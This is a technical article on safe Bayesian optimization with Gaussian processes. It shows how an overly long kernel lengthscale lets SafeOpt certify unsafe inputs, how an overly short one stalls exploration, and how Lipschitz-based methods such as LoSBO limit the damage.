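# Misspecified Lengthscales in Gaussian Process Safe Exploration

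## Gaussian processes, lengthscales and the test for a safe input

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown function by evaluating it at one input after another, when some inputs are harmful and it isn't known in advance which ones. The standard formulation sets a safety threshold h and counts an evaluation as unsafe if the function's value is below h. A common approach models the function with a Gaussian process, which predicts the value at every untried input and gives each prediction an error bar. The algorithm then tries only inputs whose error bar lies entirely above h. How fast the error bars widen with distance from the data depends on a model parameter called the lengthscale, which the user has to set, often before collecting any data. If the lengthscale is too long, the error bars are too narrow and unsafe inputs can pass the test, while a lengthscale that is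 too short makes them so wide that almost no untried input passes.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, faced this problem when tuning the position controller of a small four-rotor drone. The controller has two gains, one multiplying the position error and the other the velocity. They scored each pair of gains by a five-second flight in which the drone had to shift its position by one metre. They searched 10,000 pairs between −0.6 and 0.1, deliberately including positive gains, which certainly crash the drone. The search started from (−0.4, −0.4), which flies the drone badly but stably. An ordinary optimizer would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the model was least certain, and that controller is unstable. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, addressed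 the same problem in medicine when choosing electrode settings for spinal cord stimulation, where bad settings are often painful.

### The posterior and the kernel

Write f for the unknown function and suppose that t evaluations at inputs x₁, …, x_t have returned noisy measurements y₁, …, y_t. A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the function values at x and x′ correlate before any data come in. Its prediction after the data, the posterior, has a mean μ and a variance σ², which Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, write as

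$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y_{1:t}$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x)$$

Here k_t(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the measured inputs, K_t is the matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The prior mean is zero and k(x, x) = 1.

With a single measurement y at distance r, the mean is k(r)·y/(1+λ) and the variance is 1 − k(r)²/(1+λ). Near the measurement, the mean follows y and the variance is small. Far away, the mean returns to 0 and the variance to 1. For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the measurements lie but not on their values, so surprising data do not widen the error bars.

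The two kernels that matter most here depend only on the distance r between inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is

$$k(r) = \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

where θ is the lengthscale. Under it the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The Matérn kernel has a second parameter ν, which controls how smooth the modelled functions are:

$$k(r) = \frac{2^{1-\nu}}{\Gamma(\nu)} \left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\, r}{\theta}\right)^{\nu} B_\nu\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\, r}{\theta}\right)$$

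with B_ν a modified Bessel function. For ν = 3/2 this reduces to (1 + √3 r/θ)·exp(−√3 r/θ), with correlations of 0.48, 0.14 and 0.03 at the same three distances. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used this version for the drone, with a lengthscale of 0.05 for each gain, so the range of each gain was 14 lengthscales wide. They chose the value to express a belief that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain leads to very different performance.

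Some papers write the squared-exponential kernel as exp(−r²/θ²), without the factor of 2 in the denominator. Dividing θ by √2 makes it comparable with the lengthscales used here. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports a lengthscale of 0.2/√2, about 0.14, which is probably such a conversion from 0.2.

### Function spaces and valid pairs

A safety guarantee needs an assumption about f itself, and the usual one is stated in terms of the kernel. Every kernel k has a function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It contains all weighted sums f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where each k(x, xᵢ) is a bump centred at the input xᵢ, together with the limits of such sums. The norm ‖f‖ measures how complex f is relative to the kernel. For a finite sum, its square is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so a single bump k(x, xᵢ) of height 1 has norm 1.

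The norm limits how steep a function can be. An inequality that Chowdhury and Gopalan use to explain it amounts, when k(x, x) = 1, to

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\| \sqrt{2\,(1 - k(r))}$$

For the squared-exponential kernel, the right-hand side is at most ‖f‖·r/θ. A function of norm B therefore has slope at most B/θ, so doubling the lengthscale halves the slope that a given B permits. B can also absorb any multiplicative scale on the kernel, as *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) points out, so setting k(x, x) = 1 loses no generality.

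It is tempting to speak of the function's true lengthscale. That makes sense if somebody drew f at random from a Gaussian process with a known θ. A drone's performance curve is a fixed function, though, and a fixed function generally belongs to the spaces of many lengthscales, with a different norm in each. Take the bump f(x) = exp(−x²/2) on the real line and the squared-exponential kernel. A calculation with Fourier transforms gives

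$$\|f\|_\theta^2 = \frac{1}{\theta\sqrt{2-\theta^2}} \quad \text{for } \theta < \sqrt{2}$$

and an infinite norm from θ = √2 upwards. The norm is 1 at θ = 1, as it should be. It is 1.23 at θ = 0.5, 2.66 at θ = 0.1 and 1.89 at θ = 1.4. What can be right or wrong about this function is therefore a pair (θ, B), which is valid if f lies in the space for θ with norm at most B. The pairs (0.1, 2.7), (1, 1) and (1.4, 1.9) are all valid. The pair (1.4, 1) is not, because B is too small for that lengthscale, and no B at all rescues θ = 1.5. In what follows θ is the assumed lengthscale, θ* is one that is valid for the true function together with some B, and "too long" means that the pair in use is not valid.

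Fiedler and colleagues make the same point about the assumption in general: even with the right family of kernels, a mismatch in the lengthscale can leave f outside the space. Choosing the norm bound B is no easier. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that there is currently no way to derive a reliable bound from what engineers normally know about a system.

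### The confidence bound

Given a valid pair, the posterior yields error bars with a guarantee. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs x and all rounds t at once,

$$|f(x) - \mu_{t-1}(x)| \le \beta_t\, \sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$$

where R bounds the size of the noise (in the sub-Gaussian sense, which covers both Gaussian and bounded noise), γ is the information gain, and the theorem sets λ just above 1. The confidence multiplier β is the number of posterior standard deviations that the error bar extends on each side. Its two terms come from two sources of error. Even with noiseless measurements the mean can miss what f does between them, and for a function of norm at most B this miss never exceeds Bσ. The second term covers the noise.

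The information gain γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about the function under the model. It is the maximum of ½ ln det(I + K_t/λ) over all choices of t inputs. With λ = 1, this expression equals 0.35 for one measurement. A second measurement at the same input raises it to 0.55, while one far away raises it to 0.69 because the first measurement doesn't help predict the second. With a shorter lengthscale, the model treats the function's values at more inputs as nearly uncorrelated, so γ_t increases, and so does β.

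The guarantee holds for a fixed function f with random noise, and f need not be drawn from a Gaussian process. Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that the Gaussian process is only an aid to designing the algorithm. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process are rougher than those in the kernel's space and do not lie in it, as Berkenkamp and colleagues note. For this reason, the usual rule of two standard deviations does not carry over to a band that must hold at every input and in every round.

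Sui and colleagues use a different notation, writing the multiplier as the square root of β and letting B bound the squared norm. Converted to the convention above, their multiplier is √(2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)). With B = 1, noise of size 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 700, against 5.6 from Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula. Most practical work has used neither formula. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause set β = 2 for the drone, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of this class of safe algorithms that avoided such a heuristic. The theorem does not cover a fixed β = 2, although it may work well.

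### Regret

Without a safety constraint, a good way to optimize f is to evaluate it in each round at the input with the largest upper confidence bound μ + βσ. The usual measure of success is regret, which in round t is max f − f(x_t), the shortfall from evaluating x_t instead of the best input. The cumulative regret R_T is the sum over T rounds. An algorithm is called no-regret if R_T/T tends to zero, although R_T itself may still grow without limit. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that, with high probability, R_T for this rule is at most a constant times √T·(B√γ_T + γ_T). For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_T grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1), so the average regret R_T/T tends to zero.

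Sui and colleagues plot a different quantity under the same name. It is the best value that safe exploration could reach minus the best value found so far. An algorithm that ignores safety can make it negative.

### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that chooses each input only from a growing set of inputs certified as safe. It works on a finite set of inputs and needs a seed set S₀ of inputs that the user already knows to be safe. The original version also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the values of f at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

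1. Compute the interval μ ± βσ at every input and intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds. Call the lower end l(x) and the upper end u(x).
2. Update the certified set. An input x′ enters if some already certified x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance. With h = 0, L = 2 and l(x) = 0.6, everything within 0.3 of x passes.
3. Find the expanders. These are certified inputs that might enlarge the set: if f(x) turned out to be as high as u(x), at least one new input would pass the test in step 2.
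4. Find the maximizers, the certified inputs whose upper end u(x) is at least as high as the best lower end in the certified set. The optimum may still be at any of them.
5. Among the expanders and maximizers together, evaluate f where the interval is widest, and update the Gaussian process with the result.

Every evaluation is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if the confidence bound holds, L is correct and the seed is safe. After finitely many rounds, SafeOpt also comes within any chosen ε of the best value it can reach safely. That value may lie below the global maximum, because no safe algorithm can reach a higher peak on the far side of an unsafe valley. The number of rounds the proof requires grows with β²γ.

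For the drone, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune. Their certified set is simply every input with

$$\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) \ge h$$

and to find expanders they add an imaginary noiseless measurement of height u(x) at x, then check whether any new input would pass. Sui and colleagues had already remarked that one can run SafeOpt this way in practice, by setting L to infinity. The variant became popular in robotics. Fiedler and colleagues keep the Lipschitz constant, on the ground that an algorithm should use such knowledge where it exists, and an engineer can sometimes get a value for L from physics or from a detailed simulation.

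The two versions differ in how much they depend on the kernel. In the original, the kernel determines the lower bound at inputs already certified, and L controls the step from there to new ones. This limits the damage from a bad lengthscale only if L is obtained independently of the kernel. In their synthetic experiment, Sui and colleagues estimated L from functions drawn from the Gaussian process, so any error in θ carries over to L. The original also intersects intervals across rounds, so an input stays certified even if the certification was a mistake, whereas the variant recomputes the set from the current posterior and can withdraw a certificate.

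In the variant, the test relies on the kernel alone to extend safety from measured inputs to unmeasured ones. Far from the data, μ returns to 0 and σ to 1, so the lower bound falls to −β and the test fails for any h above −β. The reach is the greatest distance from the data at which an input still passes. Even at a measured input, the lower bound is normally somewhat below f. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause therefore could not set the threshold equal to the performance of the starting gains, because no neighbouring pair would have passed. Both kernels depend on distance only through r/θ, so with β fixed, the reach of a single measurement is exactly proportional to the assumed lengthscale, whatever the true function is.

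## Why a lengthscale that is too long certifies unsafe inputs

### The reach of a single observation

With one noise-free observation the reach has an exact formula. Put the observation at 0, let its value be y > 0, and set the threshold at h = 0. At distance r the posterior mean is k(r)·y and the standard deviation is √(1 − k(r)²), so the model certifies an input when

$$k(r)\,y \ge \beta\sqrt{1-k(r)^2}$$

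Squaring both sides gives k(r)² ≥ β²/(y² + β²). For the squared-exponential kernel k(r)² = exp(−r²/θ²), and taking logarithms gives

$$r \le \theta\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{y^2}{\beta^2}\right)}$$

The right-hand side is the reach. With y = 1 and β = 2 the square root is 0.472, so the reach is 0.047 for θ = 0.1 and 0.189 for θ = 0.4. When y is well below β, the reach is roughly θy/β, so a lengthscale four times too long extends the reach about as much as a confidence multiplier four times too small. Measurement noise lowers the square root slightly, to 0.460 for a noise variance of 0.01, but the reach remains proportional to θ.

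This formula depends on the true function only through y, so two functions that agree at 0 get the same certificate, however much they differ a short distance away.

### A worked example

Take a function made of two bumps with lengthscale θ* = 0.1:

$$f(x) = 1.299\,k(x,0) - 0.922\,k(x,0.15)$$

The coefficients give f(0) = 1 and f(0.15) = −0.5. The squared norm is 1.299² + 0.922² − 2·1.299·0.922·0.325 = 1.76, where 0.325 is the correlation between the two centres, so the norm is 1.33. The function crosses zero at x = 0.098 and is negative everywhere to the right, so with h = 0 every input beyond 0.098 is unsafe.

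With one noise-free measurement at 0 and β = 2, a model with θ = 0.1 certifies inputs up to 0.047. At input 0.15 it predicts 0.32 ± 1.89, an interval that contains the true value of −0.5. This is guaranteed because, without noise, the confidence bound holds whenever β is at least the function's norm, which is 1.33 here.

With θ = 0.4, the correlation between 0 and 0.15 rises to 0.93, so the model predicts 0.93 at 0.15 with a standard deviation of only 0.36. The lower bound is +0.21, so the model certifies the input, but the true value is four standard deviations below the prediction. The model wrongly certifies every input from 0.098 to 0.189.

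SafeOpt would quickly evaluate an unsafe input, because it favors inputs in the certified set with wide confidence intervals, and the widest are at the two ends, −0.189 and 0.189. The function's value at the right-hand end is −0.64. A rule that stayed near the measured input would do far less damage with the same wrong lengthscale.

A twofold overestimate, θ = 0.2, stays narrowly safe after one measurement. Its reach is 0.094, and any factor above 2.07 would extend the reach past 0.098.

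### More data can make it worse

More data can make the model with θ = 0.4 more overconfident. After a second noise-free measurement at −0.05, where the function's value is 1.02, the model's prediction at 0.15 falls slightly, from 0.93 to 0.85, but the standard deviation drops from 0.36 to 0.12, so the lower bound rises to 0.60. The true value is now about 11 standard deviations below the prediction, and the certified set extends to 0.28.

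The two measurements lie on either side of the function's peak and happen to have nearly the same value. Under a lengthscale of θ = 0.4, nearly equal values at inputs 0.05 apart are strong evidence that the function is flat for some distance around them. Under θ = 0.1 they are much weaker evidence, and that model certifies only up to 0.059. After the second measurement, the model with the twofold overestimate, θ = 0.2, also certifies unsafe inputs. Its certified set now extends to 0.132, where the function's value is −0.36.

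The result depends heavily on where the second measurement falls. At +0.05 it would have returned 0.59, the model would have captured the downward slope, and the edge of the certified set would have moved back from 0.189 to 0.113, which is still slightly unsafe. Noise also slows the effect. With a noise variance of 0.01 and measured values equal to the true ones, the second measurement at −0.05 raises the lower bound at 0.15 from 0.18 to 0.23 and the error from 3.8 to 4.2 standard deviations.

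Estimating the lengthscale from the data may not help, since the estimate can also be too long. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the lengthscale under which the measured values are most probable. Given only the two values 1.00 and 1.02, it picks θ ≈ 2.3, which is 23 times θ*. With that lengthscale, the true value at 0.15 is roughly 350 standard deviations from the prediction. Safe exploration also starts with very few points, all from the region already known to be safe.

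Berkenkamp and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a function that is almost linear except for one bump, which contains the maximum. Although their prior favoured short lengthscales, most of the posterior probability was on lengthscales significantly longer than the true ones, and the band of two standard deviations did not contain the function. They attribute this more to the model's assumptions than to the estimation method. A Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on distance assumes that the function varies at a similar rate everywhere, so a smooth stretch in one place counts as evidence that the function is smooth elsewhere.

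Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, study the maximum likelihood estimate of the lengthscale from noise-free measurements of a fixed function f of one variable. They prove that if f lies in the space for some lengthscale θ, the estimate will not fall below θ in the limit. If f has no frequencies above some cutoff, the estimate grows without limit, at least as fast as a constant times √(ln n) after n measurements. These lower bounds protect against lengthscales that are too short, but a safety argument needs an upper bound.

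### How the function leaves the space

The confidence bound asks for a valid pair (θ, B), and the example fails because no valid pair contains θ = 0.4. To see why, write the norm in terms of frequencies. With f̂ for the Fourier transform of f, Pramanick and Karvonen give the norm for the squared-exponential kernel on the real line as

$$\|f\|_\theta^2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\theta}\int |\hat f(\omega)|^2\, \exp\left(\frac{\theta^2\omega^2}{2}\right) d\omega$$

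The exponential penalises high frequencies, and the penalty becomes much steeper as θ grows. For a bump of lengthscale θ*, |f̂(ω)|² decays like exp(−θ*²ω²), so the integrand behaves like exp((θ²/2 − θ*²)ω²), and its integral is finite only if θ < √2·θ*. A sum of finitely many kernels of lengthscale θ* with different centres has the same decay rate, so it is also outside the space once θ reaches √2·θ*, an overestimate of 41% (θ = 0.141 in the example).

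The table gives the norm of the example function at several assumed lengthscales. The third column gives the reach of one measurement of 1 when β equals the norm, the smallest value that the noise-free theorem allows. The last column gives the reach when the user keeps β = 2.

| Assumed θ | Norm of f | Reach with β = norm | Reach with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.33 | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| 0.12 | 1.57 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
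| 0.13 | 1.85 | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| 0.14 | 3.01 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| 0.20 | infinite | none | 0.094 |
| 0.40 | infinite | none | 0.189 |

Up to θ ≈ 0.133 the norm is below 2, so β = 2 is a correct multiplier for any noise-free data. Past that point the last column keeps growing, but its values are no longer justified. The third column shows that even while the pair is valid, lengthening θ gains almost nothing, because the rising norm offsets nearly all of the extra reach.

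Finite sums of bumps tolerate some lengthening of the lengthscale. The space for θ* also contains infinite sums whose Fourier transforms decay only just fast enough to belong, and any increase in the lengthscale excludes them. A function with no frequencies above a cutoff belongs to the space for every θ, although its norm eventually grows exponentially in θ². Whether a lengthscale 20% too long is harmless therefore depends on the function's high frequencies, and a handful of measurements provides very little information about those.

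Because the spaces are nested, only lengthening θ can exclude f. Steinwart and Christmann (2008), in the chapter *Kernels and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, prove that the space for a longer lengthscale is contained in the space for a shorter one. *Approximation beats concentration?* (2018) describes the same relation in terms of kernel width, with a wider kernel shrinking the space and adding no new functions. Shortening θ keeps f in the space and raises its norm by a limited amount.

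For the squared-exponential kernel, no other function in the space can agree with f even on a small interval, so restricting attention to the inputs that matter in practice doesn't help. Functions in the space are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. Steinwart and Christmann show that every function in the space on an interval extends to the whole line with exactly the same norm.

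The objection is stronger for SafeOpt, which uses a finite set of inputs. On finitely many points the kernel can always reproduce the values of f with some finite norm, but that norm can be very large, and it grows as the set gets finer. It is easy to compute with an identity in Pramanick and Karvonen. If each value is predicted from the ones before it and each error is measured in standard deviations, the sum of the squared errors is the squared norm of the smallest function that fits all the values. For θ = 0.4 and the inputs 0 and 0.15, this norm is 4.1, and adding −0.05 raises it to 10.9. For θ = 0.1 it never exceeds 1.33, however many inputs one adds. The error of 11 standard deviations found earlier is thus a direct result of f not belonging to the kernel's function space.

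### Repairing the error with a larger multiplier

Keeping an uncertain lengthscale and choosing a generous β delays the certification of unsafe inputs but doesn't restore the guarantee. In the example, with θ = 0.4 and one measurement at 0, a multiplier of 4.03 would have been enough to stop the certified set at 0.098. After the second measurement at −0.05, it would have taken 14.8. The user has to choose the multiplier before seeing the data it depends on, and with f outside the space, the theorem gives no finite B from which to compute it.

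Matérn kernels are more lenient. Their penalty on high frequencies grows only like a power of ω. In d dimensions it is proportional to

$$\theta^{2\nu}\left(\frac{2\nu}{\theta^2}+|\omega|^2\right)^{\nu+d/2}$$

Replacing θ* by a longer θ multiplies this by less than (θ/θ*)^(2ν) at every frequency, and by nearly that much at very high frequencies. So f stays in the space, and its norm grows by at most a factor of (θ/θ*)^ν. For a fourfold overestimate, that is up to 8 with ν = 3/2 and 32 with ν = 5/2. As ν increases, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel and this bound goes to infinity, which is consistent with the squared-exponential norm becoming infinite at √2·θ*.

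With a Matérn kernel, a larger multiplier can in principle repair a lengthscale that is too long, provided the user knows by how much it might be too long. Suppose f has norm 1.33 in the Matérn space with ν = 3/2 and θ* = 0.1. Without noise, β = 1.33 is enough, and a single measurement of 1 then has a reach of 0.048. A user who assumes θ = 0.4 must multiply β by 8, to 10.6, to cover the worst case, and the reach falls to 0.022. This is less than half the reach of the valid short lengthscale, so a user who expects an error of this size would do better to shorten θ.

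The difference between the two families is a reason to hesitate before using the squared-exponential kernel in safety problems, but the kernel remains common. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune the tilt and beam width of mobile network antennas in simulation under a constraint on coverage. They chose the squared-exponential kernel because the safe optimization literature commonly uses it and because it is smooth, but that smoothness makes a wrong lengthscale hard to repair.

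### What a Lipschitz constant can prevent

The original SafeOpt has a second safeguard, a Lipschitz constant L. The certified set may extend at most (l − h)/L from an input with lower bound l. The example function is nowhere steeper than 12.6. Suppose the user knows this from physics and sets L = 12.6. After the measurement at 0, SafeOpt certifies inputs up to 1/12.6 = 0.079. These inputs are all safe, and this limit does not depend on the assumed lengthscale.

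In the next round, the rule may also step from inputs that it has certified but never measured, where l comes from the model. Suppose the second measurement is again at −0.05 and θ = 0.4. At 0.079 the model's lower bound is 0.85, but the true value is 0.23. A step of 0.85/12.6 = 0.067 from there extends the certified set to 0.146, well into the unsafe region. A correct Lipschitz constant therefore limits the length of each step, but not the error in the value from which the step starts.

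Fiedler and colleagues remove this weakness in an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which steps only from measured inputs. It needs a number E that the noise never exceeds, and it certifies x′ after measuring y at x if

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

The true value at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L times the distance, so every evaluation is safe with certainty for any kernel, lengthscale and β. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified input to try next, so a bad lengthscale can waste evaluations but can't cause an unsafe one. In the example, LoSBO certifies nothing beyond 0.079 after the two measurements, whatever θ is.

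SafeOpt's proof that exploration eventually reaches everything it safely can does not carry over to LoSBO, because it relies on the model helping to extend the certified set. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* suggests that there may be pathological cases in which LoSBO fails to explore properly, though none appeared in its experiments. Safety also now depends on the Lipschitz bound L. The paper notes that estimating L from data doesn't solve this, because the estimate requires evaluations of f, which must already be safe.

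It is tempting to get L from the kernel instead, by using the slope limit B/θ of the squared-exponential kernel. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, a result in Steinwart and Christmann gives the limit √3·B/θ. With ν = 1/2 the functions need not have a finite slope at all, only a weaker form of continuity. (Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives conditions on the kernel for both kinds.)

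With a valid pair of θ and B, the derived Lipschitz constant B/θ works well. In the example it is 1.33/0.1 = 13.3, only slightly above the true maximum slope of 12.6. With θ = 0.4 and the same B, it is 3.3, about a quarter of the true maximum slope. A single measurement of 1 then certifies inputs up to 0.30, further than the 0.189 the model certified without a Lipschitz constant. The slope limit holds only for functions in the space with norm at most B, and with θ = 0.4, f isn't one of them. Because the constant is derived from θ, it can't be used to check whether θ is right.

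## Why a lengthscale that is too short stops exploration

### One certified input and no neighbour

The reach of a measurement is proportional to θ. With a measured value of 1, β = 2 and h = 0, the reach is 0.047 for θ = 0.1 and 0.012 for θ = 0.025. Suppose the algorithm chooses from a grid with spacing 0.02, about the spacing Sui and colleagues used in their synthetic tests (50 × 50 inputs on the unit square), and the user knows input 0 is safe. The model certifies two neighbours on each side with θ = 0.1 but none with θ = 0.025, even if the true function is flat. With the shorter lengthscale, it predicts 0.73 at input 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the lower bound is −0.65, which is below h.

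Without noise, measuring again at 0 adds nothing. With a noise variance of 0.01, endless repetition averages the noise away but raises the reach only from 0.0115 to 0.0118. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) proves a result of this kind for a later safe algorithm. Either the certified set expands at some point, or the uncertainty converges to an irreducible level, which is the uncertainty that remains when f is known exactly on the certified set. At 0.02, that level is the standard deviation of 0.69.

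A larger seed set does not necessarily free a stuck search. After a long row of evenly spaced measurements, all equal to 1, the model certifies the next input only if the spacing is at most about 0.73θ. For θ = 0.025 this limit is 0.018, which is smaller than the grid spacing, so the search would stay stuck even if the user had measured every grid input to the left of 0. A seed value of at least 1.89 would free it, as would a finer grid. On a continuous domain, a noise-free measurement above the threshold always lets the model certify other inputs nearby, so exploration slows but never stops completely.

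SafeOpt doesn't detect that the search has stalled. Sui and colleagues suggest stopping when the widest interval among the expanders and maximizers is at most ε. In the stalled search, the seed is the only maximizer and there are no expanders, so the search meets this condition almost at once and the algorithm returns the seed as the optimum. The data can't correct θ either. If all measurements are at one input, every entry of the kernel matrix is 1 for any lengthscale, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish between lengthscales.

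Exploration is more likely to stall when there are several safety constraints. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends SafeOpt to robots that must satisfy many constraints, each with its own unknown function. An input has to pass the safety test for every constraint, so one constraint with a very short lengthscale can stop the search even if the others would let it continue.

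An unsafe gap between safe regions stops the search even when the lengthscale is right, so experts have to supply safe data from each region. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using data from a related task. A lengthscale that is too short can stop the search in the same way inside a single connected region, because the model treats the next safe input as if it lay across a gap.

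### Slow exploration

Even when the grid is fine enough to avoid a stall, a short lengthscale still requires more evaluations. If each new measurement extends the certified set by its own reach, crossing an interval of length 1 on which f stays close to 1 takes 22 evaluations with θ = 0.1 and 85 with θ = 0.025. Earlier measurements lengthen the steps, and at 0.73θ per step the counts fall to about 14 and 55. In both cases, the shorter lengthscale requires about four times as many evaluations.

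The ratio grows quickly with dimension if the algorithm has to cover a region and not just cross it. A grid over the unit square whose spacing equals the reach has about 480 inputs for θ = 0.1 and 7,200 for θ = 0.025. In three dimensions it has about 11,000 and 610,000. In general, making the lengthscale four times shorter in d dimensions multiplies the count by 4^d, which is 1,024 in five dimensions. SafeOpt measures only expanders and possible maximizers, so it may need far fewer measurements, but it has to certify every input on the way to the optimum.

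### SafeOpt's exploration guarantee

Sui and colleagues prove a bound on how long exploration can take. They first define what a safe algorithm could reach if it learned f to within an error of ε. Starting from the seed set S₀, add every input x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies

$$f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

and repeat until nothing new enters. Call the result R̄_ε(S₀). With the same probability 1 − δ that covers safety, the algorithm's recommended input is within ε of the best value in R̄_ε(S₀) from round t* onwards. The round t* is the first t that satisfies

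$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t} \ge \frac{8\,\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\right)}{\varepsilon^2\,\ln(1+1/\lambda)}$$

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of inputs that are reachable with ε = 0.

The lengthscale affects the bound on the number of rounds through γ and through β, which depends on γ. Berkenkamp and colleagues show that dividing the lengthscale by 4 multiplies the known upper bound on γ by 4^d for the squared-exponential kernel and by 4^(2ν+d) for the Matérn kernel, which is 256 for ν = 3/2 in one dimension. In the multiplier that Sui and colleagues use, β² is roughly proportional to γ, so β²γ grows roughly as γ². With the squared-exponential kernel, dividing the lengthscale by 4 therefore raises the bound on the number of rounds about 16-fold in one dimension and 256-fold in two, ignoring logarithmic factors.

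The theorem's absolute numbers are no guide to practice. With 50 reachable inputs, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, B = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, it requires about 2.4 trillion rounds if γ stays at 5 and about 50 trillion if γ stays at 20. Fiedler and colleagues add that the guarantee is informative only if γ grows slowly enough with t, which depends on the kernel. Their version of SafeOpt replaces the worst-case γ in the multiplier with the information in the measurements actually taken, so a short lengthscale inflates the multiplier less when the measurements cluster. With λ = 1, ten measurements at one input carry 1.20 units of information for any θ, while ten measurements at inputs that are uncorrelated under the model carry 3.47.

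The theorem guarantees that SafeOpt will explore everything reachable. This rules out the stall on the grid for the original algorithm with a Lipschitz constant that comes from outside the kernel, because the step of 0.079 found earlier for L = 12.6 doesn't depend on θ. If the user instead derives L from the kernel's slope limit B/θ, L is 53 even with B left at 1.33, the step is 0.019, and the search stalls again.

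The guarantee is trivial for the variant without a Lipschitz constant. If L is set to infinity, no input outside the seed set satisfies the inequality above, so R̄_ε(S₀) equals S₀ and an algorithm that returns the best seed satisfies the guarantee.

### What shortening does to the norm

Because the spaces are nested, a shorter lengthscale at least keeps f in the kernel's space. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proves a limit on how much its norm can grow. If f lies in the space for lengthscales θ₁, …, θ_d, one for each input dimension, then for any shorter lengthscales θ′₁, …, θ′_d

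$$\|f\|_{\theta'}^2 \le \left(\prod_{i=1}^d \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i'}\right)\|f\|_\theta^2$$

The proof compares the two kernels frequency by frequency. The squared norm is the integral of |f̂|² divided by the kernel's Fourier transform. Shortening the lengthscales stretches this transform over a wider range of frequencies and lowers its peak to Πθ′ᵢ/θᵢ times its old value. Because the transform never increases with frequency, the new transform is at least Πθ′ᵢ/θᵢ times the old one at every frequency. The squared norm therefore grows by a factor of at most Πθᵢ/θ′ᵢ.

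Shortening the lengthscale fourfold can thus multiply the squared norm by 4 and the norm by 2 in one dimension. In five dimensions the factors are 1,024 and 32. Functions made up mostly of low frequencies come closest to these limits, because it takes many narrow bumps to build something broad and flat. A bump of height 1 and lengthscale 1 has a norm of 1 at θ = 1. At θ = 0.25, its norm is 1.7 in one dimension and 14 in five.

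If the user shortens θ and leaves B alone, the new pair may not be valid. After a single noise-free measurement, the interval computed with the shorter lengthscale and the old B still contains f, but after several measurements it can fail to. This happens, for example, when f is a bump of height 1 and lengthscale θ in five dimensions, and the user assumes θ/4 but keeps B = 1. The user measures f without noise at ten inputs, one assumed lengthscale from the peak in each direction along each axis, and all ten values are 0.97. At the peak the model predicts 1.44 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so with β = 1 the lower bound is 1.13, above the true value of 1. The prediction is too high because the prior mean is zero and, under the shorter lengthscale, the ten measurements add up as largely separate evidence that the function is high. This particular error is harmless because the peak is the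 safest input, but a threshold test can't guarantee safety if its lower bound can lie above the function.

In this example, the data show that B = 1 is too small, because every function that passes through the ten values has norm at least 1.52 in the space for θ/4. Bull shows that this minimum norm never falls as data arrive and never exceeds the norm of f. Any bound below the minimum is therefore wrong, but a bound above it may also be wrong, since f may have a spike that nobody has measured yet.

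Raising B as the lemma requires makes it safe to shorten the lengthscale, but restricts exploration far more than shortening alone. The table starts from θ = 0.1 and B = 1, where one noise-free measurement of 1 has a reach of 0.083 in any dimension (with β equal to B). It then shortens θ to 0.025 and raises B to the lemma's limit.

| Dimension | Factor on the norm bound | Reach after shortening |
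|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0118 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0062 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0031 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0008 |

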